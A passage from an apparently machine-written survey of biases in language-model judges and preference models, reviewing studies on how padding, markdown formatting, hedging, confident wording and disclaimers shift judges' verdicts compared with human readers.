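| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted towards the padded answer, as it did with the repeated lists in 2023. Padding had little effect on GPT-4o. All five judges from 2026 shifted away from the padded answer. The shift was clearest in GPT-6.1 Sol, whose accuracy fell from 94% to 75% when the better answer was padded.

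Random inconsistency can't explain these drops. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition. Padding the better answer still changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts among the 2026 judges.

They count this as a bias because the prompt tells the judge not to let length influence the verdict. That label is debatable. Both answers in each pair are correct, and the better one is better mainly because it is clearer. Padding makes it less clear, so a human reader might also switch to the other answer. Without human verdicts on the padded pairs, we can't tell whether the judges penalize padding more than people would. Either way, the error now runs in the opposite direction from the one Zheng and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

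*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also finds little reward for length. The verbosity bias was below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench answers, and below 0.005 for 17 of them. The paper cautions that these figures come from a single prompt and one way of measuring length differences, so they may not hold for other tasks.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), where chatbots handled simulated customer complaints, chatbots that wrote more did not get higher scores from language-model judges. Longer replies tended to score lower on "interactional justice", or how the chatbot treats the customer. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may write more because the conversation is going badly.

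### Obvious filler and convincing elaboration

Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of text researchers add. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds on fifteen judges. The judges marked down statements padded with obvious filler. But when the added clause sounded authoritative and contributed no content, several judges rewarded it, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues conclude that these judges respond more to apparent substance than to length.

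In the basil example, "as we all know, basil, which is a plant, needs sun" would be obvious filler. "Basil needs sun, a factor that plays a central role in healthy growth" sounds like an explanation, but its second half gives a gardener no new information. A judge could easily penalise the first version and reward the second.

This distinction fits most of the other results. The answers that GPT-4 pasted three times and the padded answers in the October test are visibly repetitive, and judges marked them down. Soumik's expansions were meant to read as elaboration, and three of five judges favored them. The repeated lists fit less well, because GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 accepted even those, though both are much weaker models. Lukassen and colleagues tested only redundant padding, so their results don't show whether the same 2026 judges would reward a convincing but empty clause.

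Some judges still seem to favour length in ordinary answers more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B chose it 9.9 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini chose it about two points less often than the annotators.

When the annotators called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. These ties are a useful substitute for controlled pairs because the annotators saw no difference in quality, but the longer answer may still have contained more information. The judges that favored longer answers most are also older models.

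The studies agree more in their results for particular models than in their headline claims. Llama 3.3 70B favoured length both in Soumik's pairs and in *PRIMEAPE*. GPT-4o-mini rewarded the empty clauses, had the largest excess over people, and had the highest score in *Reliability without Validity*, though that score was tiny. GPT-4o was close to neutral in both studies that tested it with a simple request for a verdict and reasons. Newer models can behave differently from older ones by the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Soumik's expansions and Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised padding, but the two studies used different pairs.

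### Is "judges prefer length" still true?

GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 systematically preferred longer answers on repeated lists, but none of the five 2026 judges in the October test systematically preferred answers lengthened with irrelevant or repetitive content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this preference as true of judges in general. One of the guide's remedies, cutting answers to a fixed length before judging, could also do harm by removing real content from a thorough answer.

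The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some judges, most clearly Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, favour extra text that looks substantive, though how strongly they favour it depends on the prompt. This matters for machine text because when chatbots write more, they more often elaborate fluently than repeat themselves. However, none of these experiments compared human text with machine text, so they provide only indirect evidence about how judges choose between the two.

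On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 4.7 percentage points more often than people did, or 6.5 points excluding three judges with unreliable verdicts. If the same excess held when the machine text was always longer, length would lead a typical judge to choose machine text about five points more often than people do, and Llama-3.3-70B about ten, so any larger gap between judges and people would need another cause.

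## Do judges prefer markdown, lists and bold text to plain prose?

Most judges tested prefer formatted text to plain text with the same content, and several do so much more often than people do. The evidence is clearer than for length, because an experimenter can remove bold type without changing a word. The strength of the preference varies by judge and topic.

### Removing one pattern at a time

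In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of formatting separately. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, and had seven small open models answer them. For each pattern, such as bold type, they kept answers that contained it and made copies without it, which gave 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows how often each judge or preference model chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge would score about 50%.

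| Judge or preference model | Bold | List | Link | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 87.25% | 86.75% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 75% | 97.25% | 77.75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 84.75% | 70.5% | 64.25% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 27% | 55% | 34.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 62% | 28% | 38% |
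| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 58% | 26.5% | 72% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. They do show that "format bias" covers several separate preferences. Six of the seven models favoured bold type, but they disagreed on emojis. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX chose the version without them 85% of the time.

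The win rates also don't show how often a judge declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs, declared a tie in 19%, and preferred the plain version in 1%. For lists, it declared a tie in 53% of pairs and almost always preferred the list in the rest. Preference models that output a number almost never tie, so ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold means that bold type nearly always raised the score, perhaps by a tiny amount.

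The list column is less reliable than the others. The paper's own breakdown of wins and ties implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo instead of 75.75%, and 82% for Zephyr instead of 50%.

Some of the patterns affect more than layout. Removing a link also removes a source the reader could follow, and removing an exclamation mark makes the tone cooler. Bold type is the cleanest test of formatting because removing it leaves every word in place.

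Adding formatting could reverse GPT-4's preference between two answers. In one example, a user asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second. When Zhang and colleagues put the labels in the first answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred the first. They consider the second answer better because its notation is more rigorous. That is debatable, since its formulas appear as raw typesetting code, but the bold type changed GPT-4's preference whichever answer is better. In another example, about the last word anyone will ever speak, the answer that GPT-4 came to prefer had gained bold type and a numbered list but also lost a sentence, so formatting was not the only change. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

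### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested markdown as a whole. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one answer in markdown and another in plain prose. Both had the same content, so the correct verdict is a tie. The markdown answer came first in every original pair. To cancel position bias, Soumik added a copy of each pair with the order reversed and averaged the two results.

The score works like the one for the length pairs, so +1 means that the judge chose markdown every time.

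| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

The first column also includes a fifth topic, following instructions. Formatting was a stronger bias than length for four of the five judges. Llama scored slightly higher on length (+0.44) than on formatting, although Soumik describes formatting as the stronger bias for every judge. The gap was largest for Claude, which strongly favoured markdown but showed no preference for padded answers under the same simple prompt.

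Claude's result also depends heavily on topic. It chose markdown in every maths and factual comparison but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose. Each topic score comes from only ten questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

GPT-4o's result was nearly neutral, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold type. The two tests used different pairs, so we can't conclude that GPT-4o, the newer model, was less biased.

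One weakness of the pairs is that turning markdown into prose can change more than the layout, especially in coding answers. A code block makes a program easier to read and copy, so a judge's preference for the markdown version may be justified.

### How often people choose markdown

Soumik compared the judges with people by showing 30 of the pairs to two annotators, who chose the answer they would rather read and use. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% combined. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

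Llama's figure understates its preference for markdown because the model judges could declare a tie, while the human annotators always picked a winner. Llama chose markdown in 22 pairs, prose in one, and a tie in seven. If each tie counts as half a win for markdown, Llama's rate is 85% and GPT-4o's is 57%, the same as the human rate.

Soumik gives the human rate a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, so people's true rate could be as high as 70%, which is still well below the rates for both Gemini models and Claude. This margin accounts for the number of verdicts but not for the chance that the two annotators differ from readers in general. One of them was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the study and could see which answers had markdown. Soumik excluded the answers of a third annotator, who picked "Response 1" for every pair.

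The two remaining annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Soumik concludes that readers find the choice between the two layouts ambiguous. Alternatively, readers may have firm preferences that differ from one another.

The annotators saw rendered headings and bold type, while a judge receives only the markdown symbols. Rendering probably made markdown more attractive to the annotators, which would make the judges' stronger preference for it harder to explain as a sensible liking for clear formatting.

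A much larger set of human votes also suggests a modest preference for bold type. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. After they accounted for which chatbots wrote the answers and for other formatting, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 54%. When they also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds fell to 11%, and lists then had no clear association with winning.

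These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 57% from the controlled pairs, because the Compar:IA answers also differed in content, and in most pairs both had some formatting. But they make it unlikely that people are indifferent to bold type. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models.

Zhang and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 choices in existing datasets and found that both people and GPT-4 favoured answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The people and GPT-4 judged different answers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

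### Is structure part of quality?

Because structure often helps a reader, a judge that rewards it may be recognising a better answer.

The differences between topics fit this view. Four of Soumik's five judges showed their strongest preference for markdown in maths or factual answers, and GPT-4o did so in factual ones. None showed its strongest preference in creative writing, where headings and bullets are less useful. Similarly, in the French votes, bold type was associated with winning in explanations, summaries and advice, but had no clear association in translations. Zilinskas and colleagues treat the comparison between tasks as exploratory because they sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules.

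They also tested whether formatting distorts the ranking of chatbots. Removing its estimated influence on people's votes did not bring the ranking closer to results on tests of ability, which it should have done if formatting only added noise. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and the correlations with six other benchmarks also fell, though all the changes were small enough to be chance. One possible reason the ranking didn't improve is that better chatbots format more, so correcting for formatting removes some of the effect of their ability.

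Bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that bold type is mainly a reading aid. Perhaps it matters most at first glance. However, users decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may involve different needs or kinds of question.

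Soumik's human check answers part of the objection, because its two readers chose markdown less often than four of the five judges did. It doesn't test whether markdown helped the readers understand an answer or find a fact sooner, which can happen even when a reader prefers the look of prose. It also doesn't give results by topic. Readers might share the judges' preference in maths but reject it in stories, and then the judges would be wrong only about stories.

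### Style, facts and the overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied what judges reward when they weigh several criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge first compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

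| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect correlation for style does not show that judges prefer markdown. In this prompt, good style means varied vocabulary and sentences, creativity and a friendly tone, and the judge should penalize "unnecessary or long lists". A judge that followed these instructions would sometimes give heavily formatted text a lower style score.

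The correlation also doesn't show that style determined the verdict. A judge's general impression may affect its score on every criterion. Feuer and colleagues examined 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments with factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind several scores. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, as they would if a general impression influenced all three.

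In a more direct experiment, they altered one model's answers in several ways and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. It is worrying that false information lowered the score so little, but the two changes differ greatly in size. In the published example, the factual change is a single line of advice to make data inconsistent, whereas the sarcastic version jeers throughout. People might also reject a jeering assistant, and the experiment has no human comparison.

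Compressing the answers led to a 63% drop, but this also changed more than style, because the instructions called for removing helpful tips as well as flourishes.

#### Comparison with objective tests

Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two sets of tests that don't rely on a judge's preferences. Human votes also diverged from these tests, but less, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences.

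Feuer and colleagues gave one small Llama model a second round of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The judge's score for the model on Arena-Hard rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the model's average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score also rose by 5 points and its score for following instructions by about 2, so part of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect better answers.

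These results support the concern that judges can reward presentation at the expense of facts, but none of them isolates formatting. The evidence that judges favor markdown in particular comes from the controlled pairs. The way a verdict combines the criteria may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting preferences in a dataset where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately and the average score decided the winner.

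### Newer judges and plain-text judging

There is less evidence on 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues did not include markdown in their October tests. In another October experiment, Yin, Wu and colleagues (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026) gave wrong answers professional formatting and left the right ones plain, and three judges still chose the right answer 91% to 98% of the time. A clear error therefore usually outweighs formatting, at least for these judges. The experiment does not show whether formatting sways them when both answers are equally good, as in Soumik's pairs.

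The obvious remedy is to convert both texts to the same format before judging, which Soumik recommends but did not test. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) instead adjusts a judge's scores according to how sensitive they are to formatting. With QwQ-32B as the judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, the adjusted scores kept an 81% correlation with the original ranking. The adjustment leaves the markdown in place, so it can't show which verdicts would change if the judge saw only plain text.

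Stripping markdown would also remove some real help for the reader, such as the code block around a program.

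## Do judges reward confidence, and do they reward or penalise hedging?

Judges usually mark an answer down when it contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure", even if the answer is right. But they seldom reward emphasis, and tend to prefer a plain statement to an insistent one. Polite disclaimers also make both judges and users less likely to vote for an answer, by about the same amount.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

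Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested how judges respond to explicit uncertainty by adding phrases that express doubt (weakeners) or confidence (strengtheners) to answers of known correctness. They had GPT-4o work in the 20 weakeners and 20 strengtheners that chatbots use most, with the more common phrases appearing more often. Human annotators then checked that the results read naturally.

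Lee and colleagues' benchmark, EMBER, has two parts. In the first, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and one chatbot answer, and marks the chatbot answer right or wrong. This part has 2,000 chatbot answers, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In the second part, the judge receives an instruction with one right and one wrong answer, and has to pick the right one. Lee and colleagues showed each of the 823 pairs in both orders.

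The left half of the table shows the share of GPT-4's right answers that each judge accepted. The right half shows how often the judge picked the right answer over a wrong answer that had no marker. "Emphatic", "plain" and "hedged" describe the wording of the right answer.

| Judge | Accepted: emphatic | Accepted: plain | Accepted: hedged | Picked: emphatic | Picked: plain | Picked: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
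| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 83.3% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 70.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Weakeners, which make an answer sound unsure, distorted the judges' verdicts most. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged this way, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones when it graded them one at a time. When it compared two answers, though, it also picked the right one less often if that one was hedged.

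Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 13% when they were hedged. Hedging therefore lowered its acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, so the judges were not simply becoming more careful.

In the pairwise comparisons, all five judges also chose the right answer less often when it contained strengtheners. Strengtheners hurt wrong answers too. GPT-4o picked a hedged right answer 88.3% of the time against a plain wrong answer and 90.3% against an emphatic one, and the other four judges shifted in the same direction. Leaving out hedges therefore helps an answer, but adding "I'm certain" does not.

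Some of the penalties may come from the particular phrases used. One weakener, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", is close to a refusal to answer, so a strict grader could reasonably mark it wrong. In one emphatic example, five seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, which is odd English, and a judge might dislike it for that reason alone.

#### People checking the same answers

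Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the single answers to nine people, with three people for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. People could evidently ignore the markers when they only had to check the chatbot's answer against a reference answer. The test didn't measure whether they liked the hedged answers as much as the others.

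The penalty for hedging was larger when neither answer had to be wrong. Lee and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to them. Its preference fell by 36 percentage points, compared with 17 when one answer was right and the other wrong. A clear error seems to limit how much the wording matters, as it did with formatting. Comparisons of human and machine text often have no clear error on either side, so the larger figure may be more relevant, although Lee and colleagues had no human verdicts for this test.

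### Preference models and the choices behind them

Preference models also score plain statements highest, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open preference model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, paired with replies in various wordings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

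These scores have no natural unit, but the formula for preference models converts the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that an annotator prefers one text to the other. The gap of 3.21 between plain and emphatic wording corresponds to a 96% chance of preferring the plain wording, and the gap of 2.68 between emphatic and hedged wording corresponds to a 94% chance of preferring the emphatic wording. The model therefore penalised emphatic wording relative to plain wording about as much as it penalised hedged wording relative to emphatic wording.

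However, the replies the model scored were fragments, such as "I think it's" with no city after it, and some wordings may look more incomplete than others.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used complete answers. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", followed by the same answer, on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They tested five preference models, including the OpenAssistant one and a model that led a major benchmark for such models. If r is the score, they argue that a good preference model should follow this order:

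r(right, plain) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain)

All five models failed to follow the last part of the rule, scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. Their accuracy at picking out right answers also fell by 22.6% on average when those answers were hedged. So the bias is still present in newer preference models, and it does not depend on unfinished replies.

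The last part of the rule assumes that a hedged mistake does less harm than a confident one. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this. They showed 25 people the start of a chatbot's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when it used a strengthener, and nearly as often when it made a plain statement. When it used a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Emphasis may add so little because a plain statement sounds confident to most readers.

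#### Do annotators dislike hedging too?

Preference models learn from people's choices, so Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). When the two kinds were paired, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They did not prefer emphatic texts to plain ones, and if anything leaned towards plain.

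These differences are small compared with the gaps in the model's scores. They may also reflect content, because a writer who says "I'm not sure" often knows less and gives a worse answer. The nine people who checked EMBER's answers didn't have that reason to mark hedges down, because every version had the same content.

The two results suggest that people mildly dislike hedging when they say which answer they prefer, and hardly mind it when they check facts. EMBER indicates that judges penalise hedging more than people do when grading right and wrong answers. The evidence is thinner for open-ended preferences, because no study here had people and judges choose between the same hedged and plain texts.

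### Hedged and confident research papers

The judges in EMBER are from 2024 or earlier. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer judges. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and told Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a cautious version of each, keeping the claims, evidence, structure and length unchanged. Six language models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. All six had knowledge cutoffs before 2026, so they could not know which papers the conference had accepted.

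| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Average rating, confident | Average rating, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The two versions tied in the remaining cases. Every reviewer favoured the confident version overall, but by very different amounts. Gemini favoured it only slightly, and its ratings were the least stable when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly.

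Small changes in rating could still determine whether a paper was accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Its ratings clustered around the threshold, so a shift of less than half a point was often enough to change the decision. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly everything well above 4.5, so the wording almost never changed their decisions.

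Macharla Vasu and colleagues then tried to separate the penalty for hedging from the reward for emphasis, using GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three models. Removing boosters, words that stress certainty, had a significant effect only with Claude, and adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably raise ratings. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above them. As in EMBER, the penalty for hedging was more consistent than the reward for emphasis.

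However, the original papers had little hedging to remove, so the confident versions differed from them much less than the cautious versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Because the cautious versions hedged about nine times as often as the originals, two papers with an ordinary difference in hedging would probably receive much closer ratings.

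Some of the hedges also changed what the papers claimed. In a published sample, the original describes a method for altering a paper "while preserving" its content, and the cautious version changes this to "while seeking to preserve" it. That is a weaker claim, and a careful reviewer might mark the paper down for it. On an automatic check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the check ignored hedges and boosters, so most of the gap came from the hedges. Judging whether the lower ratings were fair would require human reviewers' ratings of the same versions, which the study did not collect.

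### Confident wrong answers against hesitant right ones

A judge's bias against hedging matters most when it leads the judge to choose a false answer. Yin and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so that the wrong answers were assertive ("It is an indisputable fact that...") and the right ones tentative ("It is possible that..."). A second test added invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers. The formatting test used maths problems and presented the wrong solutions with typeset equations, labelled steps and a boxed result. The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer.

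| Judge | Assertive wording | Professional formatting | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 8.8% | 49.0% |

These error rates are upper limits on the effect of the wording. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges chose wrongly between the original answers, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. Assertive wording caused Claude to choose wrongly in at most 1.0% of cases, and each of the other judges in at most 7.6%. Confident wording therefore rarely led these judges to choose a false answer over a correct one when they had been told to choose the correct one.

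The confidence test may also be easier than its description suggests. In the one published example, the supposedly hedged answer says that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, which is a plain statement. If many of the right answers kept their plain wording, the test mostly compares plain answers with emphatic ones, and in EMBER judges tended to prefer the plain ones.

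Invented citations swayed judges far more than confident wording did, even though both tests drew on TruthfulQA. A citation appears to supply evidence for a claim, which confident wording does not. The difference resembles the one between obvious filler and convincing elaboration in the length experiments.

#### Older and specialised judges

Judges vary more in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the worse answer assertive and tone down the better one, then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

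General-purpose models lost between 5.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 35.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of their correct verdicts. Preference models lost between 6.3% and 28.1%, and four models specially trained to write judgments lost between 26.3% and 68.4%, with Prometheus-7B losing the most. Training a model to judge does not by itself stop tone from affecting its verdicts, although these four models were also fairly small.

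For 17 of the 18 judges, attractive formatting overturned more correct verdicts than assertive wording did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22.1% of its correct verdicts to formatting, nearly four times the share it lost to assertive wording. The two biases were tested on different sets of pairs, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that format bias is usually stronger.

The figures for tone could be too high or too low. Any rewriting can change a few verdicts by chance, which would inflate the figures. Filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro removed every pair in which its verdict no longer matched the human preference after the rewriting. This protected the test from accidental changes in quality, but it may also have removed the pairs in which confident wording was most persuasive, making the figures too low.

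#### Assertive summaries with the same content

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses pairs in which neither text is better, unlike the tests with a wrong answer, which show whether tone can overcome an error. A language model wrote two summaries of a document, both with the same meaning, and the researchers made one more assertive without changing its facts. The judges were five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

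The chance that a judge chose the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a simple prompt, and by 8 to 14 points with a prompt that listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. Tapwal and colleagues think that criteria such as fluency give the judge more opportunity to reward an assertive tone. In Soumik's length experiment, more elaborate prompts also made some judges favour longer answers.

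This is the best evidence here that judges can reward confidence itself, but it is fairly weak. The measure counts a shift away from the assertive summary as zero, so random variation can only push it upwards. The study gives no confidence intervals and had no human readers to compare with the judges. It also doesn't distinguish removing hedges from adding emphasis, though either would make a summary more assertive.

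### Disclaimers and refusals

A polite disclaimer, such as "results may vary", gives a judge less reason to mark an answer down than "I'm not sure" does. The closest evidence comes from *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), which compared users' votes on about 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same answers.

When users judged, answers with disclaimers had win rates 6.6 to 9.8 percentage points lower than answers without them. The gap was slightly smaller when GPT-4o judged and slightly larger when Llama did. The comparison used existing answers, so it can't show that the disclaimers themselves caused the difference. Chatbots add disclaimers more often when answering awkward questions, and those answers may also be less helpful.

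Judges and users disagreed more clearly about refusals. Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, in which the chatbot declines because the request could cause harm, from technical refusals, in which it lacks some ability or information, such as live data. Both judges treated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did. Technical refusals lost at almost the same rate with GPT-4o as with users, and Llama judged them more harshly than users did.

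Users marked down ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges did the opposite. A general liking for cautious language is unlikely to explain this, since a technical refusal can be just as polite and apologetic. Pasch suggests that the judges favour refusals that match the safety goals of their own training, but the study has no data on that training. He also doesn't assume that users are right, because a refusal can protect someone even when it annoys the person asking.

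Refusals are only partly comparable to polite hedging, because a refusal withholds the answer, whereas "results may vary" follows one. Ethical refusals also arise only with sensitive requests, so they can't explain why a judge prefers a machine-written product description or film summary. Pasch's figures for disclaimers are more relevant, and they show no special preference for disclaimers among judges.

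### Could hedging give machine text an advantage?

Judges mostly penalise explicit uncertainty, which would favour whichever text hedges less. People in the persuasion chats used more hedging terms per word than the chatbots did, and "I think" seems to be more typical of human writing. Where that is true, the penalty favours machine text. In argumentative essays it could favour human text instead, at least when the writers are non-experts, who used fewer genuine markers of uncertainty than the models.

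The size of the advantage depends on both the judge and the texts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of human texts and 10% of machine texts contain a phrase like "I'm not sure", independently of each other. The human text is then the only hedged one in 27% of pairs, and the machine text in 7%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the only hedged text in a pair loses 36 points, as it did with Llama-3-70B on ordinary answers, the machine text would gain about seven points overall. If it loses 5 points, as with GPT-4o when one answer was wrong, the gain would be about one point. The gain would probably be smaller still in product descriptions and paper abstracts, where few writers say they are unsure.

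Vagueness is the form of hedging that judges are most likely to reward, since some preference models favour vague answers. None of the experiments with weakeners tests vagueness, because "I'm not sure, but it's 53" is as precise as "It's 53". The performed hesitancy that Bakhshi found in machine essays is also untested. A judge might see it as balanced or as evasive, and we can't infer which from the penalty for "I'm not sure".

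Polite disclaimers probably make little difference to the gap between language-model judges and people, because both mark them down by similar amounts. This holds even if chatbots add disclaimers far more often than human writers do.

A confident tone could help machine text, but mainly because it doesn't express doubt. Claude and DeepSeek used more words like "absolutely" and "totally" than people did in the persuasion chats, yet in most of these experiments judges favoured such emphasis only slightly, if at all, over a plain statement. A person who writes "Water it when the soil feels dry" should therefore be at little disadvantage against a chatbot that writes "You should definitely water it when the soil feels dry", but would probably be at a greater disadvantage if they wrote "I'm not sure, but I'd water it when the soil feels dry".

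## Where do these preferences come from, and can training or prompting remove them?

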